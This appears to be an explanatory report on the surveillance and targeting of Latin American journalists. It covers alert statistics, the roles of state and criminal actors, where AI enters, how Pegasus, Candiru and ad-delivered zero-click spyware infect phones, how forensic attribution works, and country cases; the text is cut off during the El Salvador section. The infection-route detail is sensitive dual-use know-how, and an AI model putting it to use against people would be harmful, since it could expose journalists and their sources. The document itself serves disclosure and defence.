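# AI-assisted surveillance and targeting of journalists in Latin America

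## Who targets journalists in Latin America, and where AI comes in

Governments, security forces, politicians and criminal groups across Latin America watch, track and harass journalists, and some go on to prosecute or kill them. They hack phones, buy location data, use facial recognition cameras, monitor social media in bulk and organise online abuse. A few of these methods require artificial intelligence (AI), while others can be used with or without it. In many of the best-documented cases, especially those involving Pegasus and similar spyware, no published evidence shows that AI played a part.

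### The count for 2025

Red Voces del Sur, a network of 17 press-freedom organisations in as many countries, keeps the broadest tally of attacks. It began building a common register in 2017 and counts "alerts", incidents that obstruct or censor journalism and stem from the victim's work as a journalist. Its *Informe Sombra sobre la Libertad de Prensa en América Latina 2025* records 2,484 alerts and 3,230 victims for the year, including 23 murders, nine more than in 2024. Seven of the 23 murders were in Mexico, five in Ecuador, four in Peru and the rest in Central America and Colombia. Most of those killed had been investigating corruption, illegal economies or organised crime, and had already reported threats or received official protection.

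State actors carried out 50.5% of the attacks. Voces del Sur describes this figure as a share of all alerts in one chapter and as a share of identified aggressors in another, which are different measures because many attackers stay anonymous. The figure includes presidents' insults, lawsuits and ignored information requests as well as arrests and spying. In Uruguay, one of seven countries where the state's share passes 50%, the most common violation is restricted access to information.

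Only 182 alerts fall in the category closest to surveillance, violence through digital technology. The network created this category for the 2025 edition to cover hacking, doxxing (publishing a person's private details), illegal surveillance, account blocking and AI-generated disinformation. It does not count AI cases separately, so the figure does not show how often attackers used AI. The chapter on Chile describes a clear case, in which the presidential candidate Marco Enríquez-Ominami ran a television spot that used AI to caricature three journalists and falsely blamed them for a judicial operation against him. The 182 alerts do not cover all online attacks, because online threats can also fall under verbal, written and digital aggression, the largest category, with 861 alerts.

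### Why the years do not compare

The figure of 2,484 alerts is not comparable with the 3,766 in Voces del Sur's *Shadow Report 2024* (2025), because the network changed how it counts. Through 2024 it opened one alert per victim. Since 2025 it has opened one per incident and counted the victims separately, so a police charge that injures ten reporters now produces one alert instead of ten. In Ecuador, alerts fell from 194 to 129 while the number of victims rose from 194 to 225.

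The fairest comparison the data allow is between the numbers of victims, which fell about 14%, from 3,766 in 2024 to 3,230 in 2025. Even that comparison is shaky, because the network also widened its definition of a victim to explicitly include cartoonists, relatives and journalists' unions, and it counts a whole newspaper or union as a single victim. Venezuela alone went from 487 victims to 155, a drop equal to more than half of the net regional fall. Voces del Sur attributes the Venezuelan figure to self-censorship. Arrests support that explanation, since the authorities there detained 16 journalists in 2025, which the local monitor says is unprecedented in the country, even as the total number of victims fell sharply.

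Under-reporting is likely for more ordinary reasons too. Frightened people do not file complaints, the 17 partner organisations differ in staff and skill, and some alerts were still awaiting validation when the network closed its report. Three Cuban provinces registered no alerts in 2025, which the Cuban partner attributes to fear and a lack of monitors rather than to calm. Covert surveillance is probably the most under-reported, since journalists can only report spying they have discovered.

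Other monitors have the same problem. Two reviews from the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales give case counts, but neither count measures how common digital attacks are. *In Focus* (Díaz, 2024) reports that partner groups handled 411 cases in the six months to May 2024, and warns against using the figure to rank countries. Its sequel, *En la Mira 2*, published in September 2026, analyses more than 100 cases from the following twelve months.

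Murders are harder to miss, and counts of them depend less on method. According to Vanguardia's *Disminuye la violencia en contra de los periodistas en el primer semestre* (2026), the Press Emblem Campaign, a press-safety group, counted 39 journalists killed worldwide in the first half of 2026, 54% fewer than a year earlier. Mexico again had the most, with five.

### Who is watching, and what they want

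Intelligence services want access to journalists' sources and conversations. Voces del Sur reports that agents in Ecuador used profiles posing as media outlets to enter journalists' chat groups in 2025 and monitor what people wrote. Argentina's state intelligence agency, SIDE, drew up a plan to investigate people who "eroded" trust in the authorities. After the journalist Hugo Alconada Mon revealed the plan, he faced threats, attacks on his accounts and anonymous insults sent to his phone. Voces del Sur does not say who was responsible. Attribution is clearer in Cuba, where State Security, the political police, accounts for 135 of the country's 166 alerts.

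Police and soldiers more often target journalists' movements and footage. Cuba's interior ministry keeps Yunia Figueredo, who runs a community newspaper, under permanent police surveillance. Salvadoran soldiers detained three journalists who were covering the CECOT, the government's huge prison for alleged gang members, and forced them to delete their material.

Prosecutors can demand information directly from news outlets. In Honduras, the public prosecutor's office demanded that the news site Criterio.hn hand over information about the sources for an investigation it had published three years earlier. Nicaraguan law goes further by giving the state access to private communications without a court order, which leaves the government with less need to hack anyone.

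Politicians and their supporters mostly want to discredit journalists. In Peru, according to Voces del Sur, political figures have used large numbers of automated accounts to attack the press, with help from "digital mercenaries" who specialise in organising such attacks. In El Salvador, YouTubers and influencers who follow the government's line mount similar attacks. The abuse often targets journalists' private lives rather than their work. *Recomendaciones para fortalecer la seguridad y resiliencia de periodistas en América Latina* (Alorda and Weibel, 2026) quotes Alejandro Alfie, a reporter at the Argentine newspaper *Clarín*, who told a regional meeting about "digital militias" that circulate pictures of journalists' children. At the same meeting, Artur Romeu, who represents Reporters Without Borders in Latin America, called the state the main aggressor against the press, which is consistent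 with the Voces del Sur figures.

Criminal groups want to silence journalists, and sometimes to make them spread the groups' messages. In Colombia, the gang Los Mexicanos forced the journalist José Ignacio Arango to publish a video threatening the directors of a prison in Cúcuta. Illegal armed groups were behind 36.4% of verbal, written and digital attacks on journalists in Colombia in 2025. Some criminals also have contacts in the agencies that run state surveillance cameras. Díaz describes messages from the phone of Leandro Norero, an Ecuadorian drug trafficker killed in a prison massacre in 2022, that revealed links with employees of ECU-911, the emergency service that runs a national camera network. The messages don't show that Norero tracked reporters, but they suggest how a gang could use a state surveillance system instead of buying its own.

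Private companies supply many of these actors. NSO Group, an Israeli firm, sells Pegasus, which is spyware for hacking phones. Cognyte, also Israeli, sells tools for locating phones. These companies have a commercial motive, and their customers generally choose whom to watch.

### Four steps

Targeting a journalist can involve up to four steps: choosing a person, finding them, accessing their communications, and acting on the result through harassment, prosecution or violence. Many attacks skip some of these steps. A hitman shot the Colombian radio journalist Óscar Gómez as he walked into his station, and armed men killed the Guatemalan community reporter Ismael Alonzo at his front door. People in a small town usually know where the local reporter works. Voces del Sur does not describe digital tracking in any of the 23 murders of 2025.

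Technology matters more when attackers lack local knowledge and need to find out which of a thousand accounts belongs to a reporter they see as a threat, where an exile lives, or who leaked a contract.

Police and armies can choose whom to target through cyberpatrolling, the monitoring of public online content without a specific suspect. It can identify a critical reporter no officer had heard of.

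One way to find someone is to ask the phone network for their handset's position. Another is to buy advertising data, which includes the device identifiers, locations and profiles that apps and online ad auctions collect and resell. Laboratorio de Periodismo warns in *La publicidad digital se convierte en una nueva vía de vigilancia* (2026) that such data can reveal a journalist's movements, habits and meetings, and so expose their sources. This warning concerns what the data make possible and does not establish that anyone in Latin America has used them this way against a reporter. Live facial recognition can also locate people in the street by automatically comparing faces on camera with a watchlist as they pass.

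Mercenary spyware is used mainly in the third step. It is phone-hacking software that private companies sell, nominally only to governments. Once installed on a phone, it can read messages before they are encrypted, and it usually reveals the owner's location. The Ecuadorian chat infiltration and the Honduran demand for sources had the same aim but cost less.

The last step takes the most forms. Some are entirely physical or legal. Online forms include coordinated harassment, in which many accounts attack one person under common direction, and deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. A stolen chat or a photograph of a meeting can be used in harassment, a deepfake or a criminal complaint.

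### Where AI enters

"AI" here covers several technologies, which appear in different places. Machine-learning recognition is software trained on many examples to recognise a pattern, such as a face, a voice or a number plate. It is the older technology and does narrow tasks, such as checking whether two images show the same face. A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to read, summarise, translate and write. It can search ten thousand posts for those that criticise a general and draft a file on each author.

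An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An open-weight model is one that anyone can run without the developer's supervision, because its parameters, the numbers set by training, are available to download. A developer can monitor a closed model for abuse and ban customers who misuse it, but it cannot see how a ministry uses an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines.

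| Method | Main step | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberpatrolling | Choosing | Optional: officers can read posts themselves, but language models can read far more |
| Advertising data and phone-network location | Finding | Optional: the location comes from the phone, and AI can help sort the records |
| Live facial recognition | Finding; also choosing, when police identify who attended a protest | Essential: matching faces is machine-learning recognition |
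| Mercenary spyware | Getting at communications; also finding | No published evidence of it in the region's known cases |
| Coordinated harassment | Acting | Optional: people, software or both can run the accounts |
| Deepfakes | Acting | Essential, by definition |

### How good the evidence is

The evidence for surveillance claims varies widely in strength. The strongest is forensic evidence, in which an analyst finds traces of a successful intrusion on a phone or computer. These traces can often identify the product but seldom the agency that used it, so attribution, or establishing who was behind an attack, usually requires other evidence.

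Official and court records come next, and their weight depends on how far the case has gone. In January 2024, Brazil's Federal Police announced an investigation of former officials of ABIN, the country's intelligence agency, on suspicion that they had illegally monitored some 30,000 people. Díaz reports that the alleged targets included journalists and Supreme Court judges and that the tool was FirstMile, Cognyte's location software. An investigation on that scale is serious, but it is weaker evidence than a conviction. In the Norero case, prosecutors released the messages themselves, so outsiders can at least read what the investigators read.

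A contract or an invoice shows that a government has a tool, but not whom it watched. In Colombia, even the evidence of a purchase consists of reporting and a politician's word. The Israeli journalist Gur Megiddo wrote in *Haaretz* in March 2024 that Colombia had paid $13 million in cash for Pegasus. Months later, President Gustavo Petro said the same and dated the deal to 2021, under his predecessor and opponent Iván Duque. The two accounts make a purchase credible, but as Díaz relates them, neither identifies a journalist as a target.

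Everything else is allegation, from a reporter's suspicion about a hot battery to a monitoring group's summary of an incident. The infiltration of Ecuadorian press chats is also an allegation for now, because the published account names no agents and cites no documents, though it may well be true. Digital attacks are especially prone to remain allegations. In Ecuador, 61% of the cases in the digital-technology category had no identified perpetrator.

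Good evidence of surveillance often does not show whether AI was involved. Forensic traces on a phone do not show whether an officer or a program selected its owner for surveillance. A contract for an "AI-powered" monitoring system shows that the buyer had the feature, but not whether anybody used it on the press. No public evidence ties AI to the Brazilian location tracking, the reported Colombian purchase or the Ecuadorian chat groups, and an agent with a false profile and enough time could have managed the last of these without it.

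## How spyware gets into a phone, and how investigators prove it

A spyware infection usually begins when the phone receives something ordinary, such as a text message, data for a messaging app or an advertisement. This content exploits a flaw in the phone's software that lets an outsider run code without the owner's permission. That code installs the spyware, which then connects to a server the operator controls, sends back data and receives commands.

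Once spyware is on a phone, the operator can see calls, texts, email and voicemail, according to Scientific American, and some products can also turn on the microphone and camera. Encrypted messaging apps don't prevent this. If the phone belongs to a journalist, the operator also gets whatever sources have sent in confidence and can listen to meetings held near the phone.

The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the phone's maker has not yet discovered or fixed. Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* puts the price of a reliable attack on the Chrome browser at $100,000 to $300,000. In 2019 a broker offered millions for a complete no-click attack on an iPhone or Android phone. Once the maker fixes the flaw, the attack stops working on updated phones and the spyware company needs a new one. This expense helps limit the number of buyers,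 though AI systems that find flaws could lower the cost.

### Text messages with a link

A one-click attack works only if the target opens a link, so the sender needs a message that will persuade them to. In Mexico between 2015 and 2017, senders wrote these messages for particular people. Two days after gunmen killed Javier Valdez, a founder of the Sinaloa newspaper *Río Doce*, in May 2017, a colleague received what looked like a news alert naming the cartel responsible, with a link to the full story. Mexico News Daily's *Phones belonging to colleagues of slain journalist were targeted with spyware* describes repeated attempts on the phones of two of Valdez's co-workers, including this one.

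Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues (2017), in *Reckless Exploit*, had traced similar messages to NSO Group's technology. They work at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that has done much of the forensic work on spyware in Latin America. According to the Munk School's summary of the report, the targets were ten Mexican journalists and human rights defenders, a child and a US citizen.

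A text message sent to deliver spyware is useful evidence because it stays in the inbox with its date and link. Researchers can compare the link's address with servers they have already tied to a spyware company. The message alone proves only that somebody targeted the phone. Investigators need further evidence to show that the target opened the link and that the infection succeeded, so many of the early Mexican cases count as targeting rather than infection.

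### Attacks that need no click

A zero-click attack can infect a phone without the target opening a link, so the best defence against attacks that need a click doesn't work. The attacker sends data that the phone processes automatically and exploits a flaw in that processing to install spyware. The Record's *Mexican journalists targeted by zero-click spyware infections* reports on cases from 2019 to 2021 that the Mexican digital-rights organisation R3D uncovered with technical help from Citizen Lab.

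Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) reports that NSO's customers used at least three different zero-click attacks on iPhones against civil society around the world in 2022. The researchers used phone logs to reconstruct much of the last one, which they named PWNYOURHOME. The phone first received data for HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling lights and other household devices, and the HomeKit software crashed. This seems to have worked even on phones whose owners had never set up HomeKit. The phone then downloaded images through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and the software processing them also crashed. That software ran in a sealed-off compartment that Apple built to handle incoming messages safely. Pegasus started soon after the second crash, but Citizen Lab did not work out how the attack got out of the compartment.

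An earlier attack, FINDMYPWN, began with the iPhone's Find My feature. Operators used it repeatedly between June and September 2022 on two staff members of Centro PRODH, a Mexican human rights group that represents victims of military abuses. They are the only Mexican targets Citizen Lab names in the report, and neither is a journalist. The report contains no evidence that AI found the flaws or selected the targets.

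### Infection through advertisements

In October 2026, Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* provided the first public confirmation that attackers have delivered zero-click mercenary spyware through targeted advertisements, a technique the researchers call AdFection. The confirmed victims were at Al Jazeera, the international news network. Discover-Tech, an Israeli firm that presented itself as an ordinary buyer of online advertising, placed the ads.

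The technique relies on the automated auctions that websites and apps use to sell advertising space. When someone opens a page, an auction decides in a fraction of a second which ad will appear. The auction system sends prospective buyers a description of the person and the device so that they can decide what to bid. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* that this description can include a device identifier, an internet address and sometimes a precise location, which is enough for a buyer to bid on showing an ad to one specific person. Finding a known identifier in these descriptions doesn't require AI. Rijo adds that the winning ad can contain program code that runs as soon as the ad appears on the screen.

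To use the auctions this way, an attacker has to know which identifier belongs to the target. Discover-Tech ran a platform called Controlium for that purpose. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* describes it as a single service that let spyware companies profile millions of users, identify them, and hack selected individuals. Smalley (2026) reports in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* that a separate user of the platform, whom the researchers call Dark Cartographer, exploited weaknesses at mobile phone companies to match advertising identifiers with phone numbers. This match is useful because a journalist's phone number is usually easy to get, while almost nobody knows another person's advertising identifier.

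Discover-Tech also kept the malicious code away from the companies that sold and displayed its ads, as Smalley reports, so they had little to detect. Google and the trade body IAB Europe had listed the firm as an approved vendor for almost six years. Both removed it in early October 2026, days before Citizen Lab published.

#### What happened at Al Jazeera

Al Jazeera gave the researchers its network logs, which record the outside servers its devices contacted. In the logs, devices repeatedly contacted a Discover-Tech address, then a server that Candiru used to check possible victims, and then one it used to control its spyware. Candiru is an Israeli-founded spyware company that the US Commerce Department blacklisted in 2021. The researchers also recovered a spyware file from a compromised Windows computer at Al Jazeera, and the control server addresses written into it matched what they already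 knew of Candiru's systems.

The number of infections is less certain than many headlines suggest. Vanguardia's *Descubre Citizen Lab que a través de anuncios en internet espiaron* (2026) says that the attackers targeted and infected at least 45 Al Jazeera devices in 2024 and 2025. The headline of the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) mentions only targeting, and EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) says that 45 is not a count of confirmed infections. Citizen Lab says with high confidence that devices at the network "were targeted and infected", but gives no number in that sentence. The safest reading is that the attackers targeted at least 45 devices and infected some of them. Contact with a control server is strong evidence that spyware was already running, so the true number may well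 be close to 45.

#### How large the operation was

Discover-Tech left nearly four billion bidding records on a server that anyone could read. The records cover only four months, during which the firm bid on 3.77 billion chances to show an ad. La Nación's *Empresa israelí usó anuncios digitales para espiar a usuarios* reports that the bidding reached more than 120,000 websites and 75,000 apps.

Some bids lose and some winning ads carry no attack, so these figures are not a count of attacks. The ads did direct millions of devices to Candiru's servers, but in the researchers' own assessment this was probably for tracking and reconnaissance. Smalley reports that the ads also reached the internal networks of dozens of government agencies and international organisations, including NATO, and that the researchers did not say how many officials' devices the attackers had compromised.

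Rijo separates the study's direct evidence from its inferences. The direct evidence is the network logs, the spyware file, the bidding records and Controlium's source code, which Discover-Tech had also left exposed. The researchers inferred that Discover-Tech was a front that mainly served spyware companies. They also inferred which companies were behind particular Controlium accounts. The first inference looks solid because Citizen Lab found no sign of a legitimate advertising business, and Discover-Tech's board included a co-founder of the surveillance firm Circles from 2020 to 2025. Discover-Tech and Candiru did not respond to Citizen Lab's request for comment.

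#### Mexico

The published claim about Mexico is much weaker. ABC Color's *Denuncian espionaje a periodistas con anuncios de internet distribuidos también en España* (2026), a dispatch from the Spanish news agency EFE, says only that the technique "could have been used" in Spain, Mexico and other countries. To prove a Mexican case, researchers would need the kind of evidence they had at Al Jazeera: a particular device that loaded a Discover-Tech ad, contacted Candiru's servers and showed traces of the spyware. An ad appearing on a screen in Mexico City would establish very little, because the firm was bidding on billions of ad slots. The claim also doesn't identify a Mexican government customer.

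More than one company has worked on this technique. According to a *Haaretz* report relayed by Scientific American, another Israeli firm, Insanet, had developed spyware that travels through ad networks and had government approval to sell it. Vögele (2025), a researcher at the security company Recorded Future, describes a leaked invoice from 2022 concerning an ad-based system called Aladdin, which is linked to the spyware group Intellexa. Those reports showed that companies were building or offering such tools, and Citizen Lab's study shows one in use. Budington and Klosowski (2026), in *Lessons Learned From 'AdFection' and What To Do Next*, point out that malicious ads and zero-click attacks both existed already, and that the new element is using ad targeting to aim a zero-click attack at chosen people.

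### How investigators confirm an infection

Investigators examining a phone mostly read logs that it keeps for other reasons, such as records of which programs ran and which crashed. On one iPhone that Citizen Lab examined, the attacker's email address appeared in HomeKit's records about eight minutes before the logs showed Pegasus running. Pegasus normally deletes traces of itself but had failed to delete that address.

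A suspicious crash could have many causes, so researchers look for details they have already seen in confirmed cases. The phones from 2022 shared four such details with Pegasus infections from 2021, which is the main reason Citizen Lab attributes the new attacks to NSO with high confidence. Citizen Lab has not published the details because NSO would then remove them, a sensible precaution that also prevents outsiders from fully repeating the check. Apple's response offers some independent support. After receiving Citizen Lab's evidence, Apple changed HomeKit to block the route the attack had used, which it would have had little reason to do if the flaw did not exist.

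Servers provide a second line of evidence. A company that sells spyware tends to set up its servers in a recognisable way, and researchers who have learned the pattern can search the internet for it. A phone or office network that has connected to one of those servers has probably been compromised. The evidence in the Al Jazeera case is mainly of this kind, and the file from the Windows computer confirms it.

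Many investigations now begin with a warning from the phone's maker. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* calls an Apple Threat Notification a high-confidence sign that somebody targeted the device with mercenary spyware. The notification does not prove infection. In Serbia, at least 14 activists and others received warnings, and Citizen Lab is still examining those cases one by one. In another case, two journalists who received Apple warnings on 29 April 2025 let researchers analyse their phones. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* reports the first forensic confirmation, from that analysis, of spyware from the company Paragon on iPhones.

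### Why a clean result proves little

An examination can confirm an infection but can hardly ever rule one out, because spyware companies work to erase the evidence. The 2022 versions of Pegasus removed data from iPhone logs more thoroughly than earlier ones, apparently to defeat researchers. One of that year's attacks left so few traces that Citizen Lab named it LATENTIMAGE. The researchers found it on a single phone, and only because they rechecked older cases after learning what two later attacks looked like. Anyone whose phone they had examined a few months earlier could have been reassured only because nobody yet knew what to look for.

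Evidence also disappears without any action by the attacker. Risky Bulletin's *iOS 26 change deletes clues of old spyware infections* reports that a change in Apple's software wipes traces that investigators had relied on. The update that closes a security hole may also destroy the record of an earlier break-in, so journalists who suspect an old infection have good reason to get their phones examined before updating.

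The number of confirmed infections in a country is a minimum, and it depends on who gets tested. Mexico has R3D, which has worked with Citizen Lab for years, and a country with no such organisation will have fewer confirmed cases even if its government spies just as much.

### Why it is harder to name the customer

Traces on a phone rarely identify the agency behind an attack, because spyware companies sell the same product to many governments. In 2017 the researchers had circumstantial evidence linking the Mexican text messages to NSO's government customers in the country, but no conclusive evidence linking them to a particular agency. Five years later they still could not name the operator behind the Centro PRODH infections.

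Investigators had evidence of motive and timing. The first of those infections came on the day a truth commission on past military abuses opened its work, and later ones coincided with disputes over the army's role in the disappearance of 43 students. Citizen Lab calls this circumstantial evidence of government involvement, which seems right. But motive alone can point to more than one suspect. The Record reports that, in the cases from 2019 to 2021, Citizen Lab noted that the victims would have interested parts of the Mexican government and, in some cases, drug cartels.

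Documents can identify who used spyware when the evidence on a phone does not. In October 2022 Citizen Lab and R3D reported that spyware had infected the phone of Raymundo Ramos, a Mexican human rights defender. Internal papers showed that senior army officers had received a summary of Ramos's private conversations with journalists from the same period, and in March 2023 Mexican groups published documents showing that the army had used Pegasus on his phone. Spyware customers also sometimes reveal themselves by mistake. Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru's DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* describes how Uzbekistan's security service did so by running Candiru's spyware through an official government web address.

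Delivering spyware through advertisements adds another intermediary. In the Al Jazeera case, the evidence connects the ad buyer to the spyware company, and Citizen Lab's high-confidence attribution is to Candiru, a spyware seller. Identifying the government that ordered such an attack requires separate investigation.

### What protects a phone

Installing updates promptly helps against flaws that the maker has already fixed. Citizen Lab saw no successful use of the 2022 attacks on iPhones running iOS 16.1 or later, and suspects that Apple had fixed or mitigated the flaw by then. Updates cannot stop a zero-day, and both FINDMYPWN and PWNYOURHOME worked for a time on fully updated phones.

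Lockdown Mode is an optional iPhone setting that restricts certain features to give attackers fewer ways in. For a short period in 2022, it notified users when someone tried the PWNYOURHOME attack on their phone. The notifications later stopped, although NSO did not appear to have stopped using the attack, so the company may have found a way to avoid triggering them. Citizen Lab never saw PWNYOURHOME succeed on a phone with Lockdown Mode on. This is encouraging, but it concerns only one attack, and a successful infection might have gone unseen. The setting arrived with iOS 16, after the June 2022 infections at Centro PRODH. Citizen Lab recommends it to anyone at high risk, though it makes the phone somewhat less convenient to use.

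The simplest measure against malicious ads is to load fewer of them. Zack Whittaker of TechCrunch, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Government Spyware Is Another Reason to Use an Ad Blocker*, writes that ad blockers can stop malicious ad code before it reaches the browser. He is giving general advice, not reporting a test against Discover-Tech, and a browser-only blocker doesn't stop ads inside apps.

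## Documented spyware cases, country by country

Investigators have found Pegasus on journalists' phones in Mexico, El Salvador and the Dominican Republic. In Panama and Colombia, the evidence that Pegasus was purchased is stronger than the evidence that it was used against journalists. In Ecuador, the evidence so far consists of warnings from Apple and an inquiry. Nothing published on these cases shows that AI played a part.

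| Country | Evidence of use against journalists | Evidence that the state bought Pegasus |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Forensic traces on two journalists' phones; malicious text messages to many more | NSO's own lawyer named Mexico as a customer |
| El Salvador | Forensic traces for 35 journalists and activists | No public contract; the government denies being a customer |
| Dominican Republic | Forensic traces on one journalist's phone | No public contract |
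| Panama | Journalists among more than 150 people whose communications officials allegedly intercepted | A contract signed by NSO's co-founder |
| Colombia | None that names a journalist | Press reporting and a president's statement |
| Ecuador | Apple warnings to an activist and a former official | An inquiry that began in 2024 |
| Costa Rica | None | None; the president denies that a purchase is under way |

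### Mexico

#### Text messages, 2015 to 2017

Mexico's first big case rests on more than 76 text messages that Scott-Railton and colleagues collected. The messages arrived between January 2015 and August 2016, and all had links to NSO's servers. The recipients were looking into high-level corruption or abuses by the authorities. The researchers count 11 targets but describe 12 people: six journalists, the under-age son of one of them, and five members of civil-society groups. The extra person may be Rafael Cabrera, a reporter whose case Citizen Lab had already published in 2016.

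The broadcaster Carmen Aristegui and her son Emilio received the most messages. Aristegui had broken the "Casa Blanca" story, about a mansion that tied President Enrique Peña Nieto's family to a government contractor. One of two bursts of messages came in August 2015, the month an official inquiry cleared the president. At the same time, Carlos Loret de Mola, an anchor at the television network Televisa, was questioning the government's role in extrajudicial killings. Two other targets, Cabrera and Sebastián Barragán, worked at Aristegui's news site. Salvador Camarena and Daniel Lizárraga investigated corruption for the organisation Mexicanos Contra la Corrupción y la Impunidad.

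The second burst ran from April to July 2016, and the researchers link it to new revelations about killings and bribery. This overlap is weaker evidence than the August one, because almost any four months of Mexican politics in those years would have included similar revelations.

Some senders copied AMBER Alerts, the official notices about abducted children. Others sent kidnapping warnings, sexual taunts or bills for sex lines. Emilio Aristegui was in the United States when some of his messages arrived, including one disguised as a US government message. Scott-Railton and colleagues presume that the senders wanted to spy on his mother.

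The researchers think this operation shut down in August 2016 because Citizen Lab had just published its first report on Pegasus, but the operation later resumed. Javier Valdez, who had reported on drug trafficking, was murdered in May 2017. The fake news alert that followed went to Andrés Villarreal, *Río Doce*'s director of information. Ismael Bojórquez, who ran the paper, also received messages, and according to Mexico News Daily neither man opened a link. Valdez's widow, the journalist Griselda Triana, was sent Pegasus links too.

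Citizen Lab traces the messages to Valdez's widow and colleagues to a single Pegasus operator, which it calls RECKLESS-1. The same operator also targeted public health researchers. A cartel might want to know what Valdez's colleagues had learned about his death, but it has no obvious interest in those researchers. RECKLESS-1 spied only inside Mexico. Citizen Lab calls the link to the Mexican government circumstantial and leaves open which agency was responsible, or whether an official was doing somebody a favour.

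The revelations of 2017 caused a public scandal and led to a criminal investigation, which was still open five years later.

#### Confirmed infections, 2016 to 2021

Citizen Lab's *New Pegasus Spyware Abuses Identified in Mexico* (2022) documents traces of Pegasus that its researchers and R3D found on the phones of two journalists and a human rights defender. They later added an opposition politician, Agustín Basave.

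Of these cases, Ricardo Raphael's phone has the longest history of spyware targeting. He writes about official corruption and the ties between government and cartels. In May 2016, during a period of critical reporting on the disappearance of 43 students at Iguala, he received a text with a link to a video about people taking justice into their own hands. The message led to a lasting infection of his phone.

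Two more texts followed in February 2017. One came from someone posing as a fellow columnist who wanted Raphael's opinion, and the other was a fake bank notice for 23,500 pesos. The researchers attributed both to RECKLESS-1 and found no sign that either succeeded.

From 2019 the attackers no longer needed Raphael to open anything to infect his phone. Pegasus infected it around 30 October, 7 November and 16 November 2019, while he was touring with a book, a fictionalised account of the Zetas cartel and its origins in the Mexican army. Pegasus infected it again around 27 December 2020, not long after he accused the attorney general of serious misconduct in the Iguala investigation and a day after *Aristegui Noticias* cited the accusation.

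The second journalist, who has stayed anonymous, works for *Animal Político*, a news site that covers corruption and extrajudicial killings. The infection dates from around 10 June 2021, the day the journalist published a report on human rights violations by the armed forces.

The human rights defender Raymundo Ramos, whom The Record describes as a former journalist, has spent years documenting abuses by the army and navy in the border state of Tamaulipas. Pegasus infected his phone three times between 28 August and 3 September 2020, after the release of a video showing soldiers killing civilians. Ramos had spoken to the press about the killings, and during those weeks he was meeting United Nations representatives, military officials and reporters.

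All these later infections happened under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who had promised that the spying was over. At a press conference in 2019, he said his government had not bought interception systems and that such spying was now prohibited. Asked again in 2021, he said, "The government does not spy on anyone." The Pegasus Project, a 2021 investigation by a media consortium, reported that at least 50 people around him, including his wife and children, had been potential targets in 2016 and 2017.

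His first statement might be literally true, if agencies kept using a system that an earlier government had paid for. The second is very hard to defend. R3D found recent contracts between the defence ministry and companies linked to earlier Pegasus sales, and the army papers on Ramos that emerged in 2022 and 2023 come closer than the evidence in any other Mexican case to proving who the customer was. But those papers concern only Ramos, and Citizen Lab could not say which NSO customer was responsible in the cases of Raphael and the *Animal Político* reporter.

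#### How many victims there may have been

A US court filing gives some idea of how many spyware victims were never publicly identified. In 2019, NSO's customers exploited a flaw in WhatsApp to target about 1,400 people, by WhatsApp's estimate, and WhatsApp sued NSO. One exhibit lists the countries where 1,223 of those people were at the time. Mexico had the most, with 456 (37%), according to the news report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Court document reveals locations of thousands of WhatsApp victims*.

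The Israeli newspaper Calcalist gives 423 for Mexico rather than 456. The investigative outlet VSquare, citing the table that WhatsApp submitted, also gives 456, followed by 100 for India, 82 for Bahrain, 69 for Morocco and 58 for Pakistan. Calcalist gives the same numbers as VSquare for the other four countries, so its 423 is probably an error.

The exhibit counts all victims, not just journalists. WhatsApp identified more than 100 activists, journalists and other members of civil society among its 1,400 targets worldwide. Even if all of them had been in Mexico, which is very unlikely, they would probably make up well under half of the 456 counted there. Some of the rest may have been real criminal suspects, and others may be reporters nobody has identified. Runa Sandvik, a security expert quoted in heise online's *Court names details of 1223 attacks on WhatsApp users with Pegasus spyware*,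 points to the victims who received no warning, never had their phones examined or chose not to speak.

León (2026), in *Periodistas, activistas y políticos han sido espiados en América Latina con Pegasus*, gives a far larger figure of at least 15,000 people affected by Pegasus in Mexico, and credits it to Forbidden Stories, which coordinated the Pegasus Project. But the project's findings concerned people whom Pegasus customers had potentially selected for surveillance, and many of them may never have been attacked with the spyware.

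A country's presence on WhatsApp's list does not prove that its government was an NSO customer, as Calcalist notes, since Syria is listed with 11 victims. For Mexico, however, NSO's lawyer separately confirmed in court that the country was a customer at the time of the 2019 WhatsApp campaign, and a company spokesman did not dispute it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawyer names spyware customers in 2019 WhatsApp hack lawsuit*. López Obrador's first denial also came in 2019.

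#### A suspected attack in 2026

The most recent Mexican case is much less certain. María Teresa Montaño edits *The ObserverMX*, which investigates corruption in the State of Mexico, next to the capital. On 29 April 2026 she found an unknown device connected to her email account and files she did not recognise on a laptop. Two weeks earlier a stranger had emailed to ask about investigations into fraudulent contracts. In its statement *Mexican journalist, IPFA recipient Maria Teresa Montaño targeted* (2026), the Committee to Protect Journalists calls on the authorities to investigate.

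Montaño has good reason to be alarmed, because in 2021 unknown men briefly kidnapped her, threatened her and took her equipment. She has since joined the federal protection programme for journalists. But a stolen password, which costs a tiny fraction of what Pegasus does, could also explain what she found. CPJ names no spyware and reports no forensic result, and Montaño does not know whether the incident relates to a particular story. An official from the protection programme said his agency would contact her to analyse what had happened. Two state bodies that CPJ approached had no immediate comment but promised to follow up.

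### El Salvador

El Salvador has the largest confirmed group of victims in the region. Some journalists uncovered the case themselves by running Amnesty International's free testing software on their phones, and took the results to specialists. The digital-rights organisation Access Now, Citizen Lab and four other groups then corroborated that Pegasus had infected the devices of 35 journalists and activists between July 2020 and November 2021. *Pegasus Attacks In El Salvador*, an Access Now release carried by the New Zealand site Scoop, describes one device that the attackers reinfected more than 40 times.

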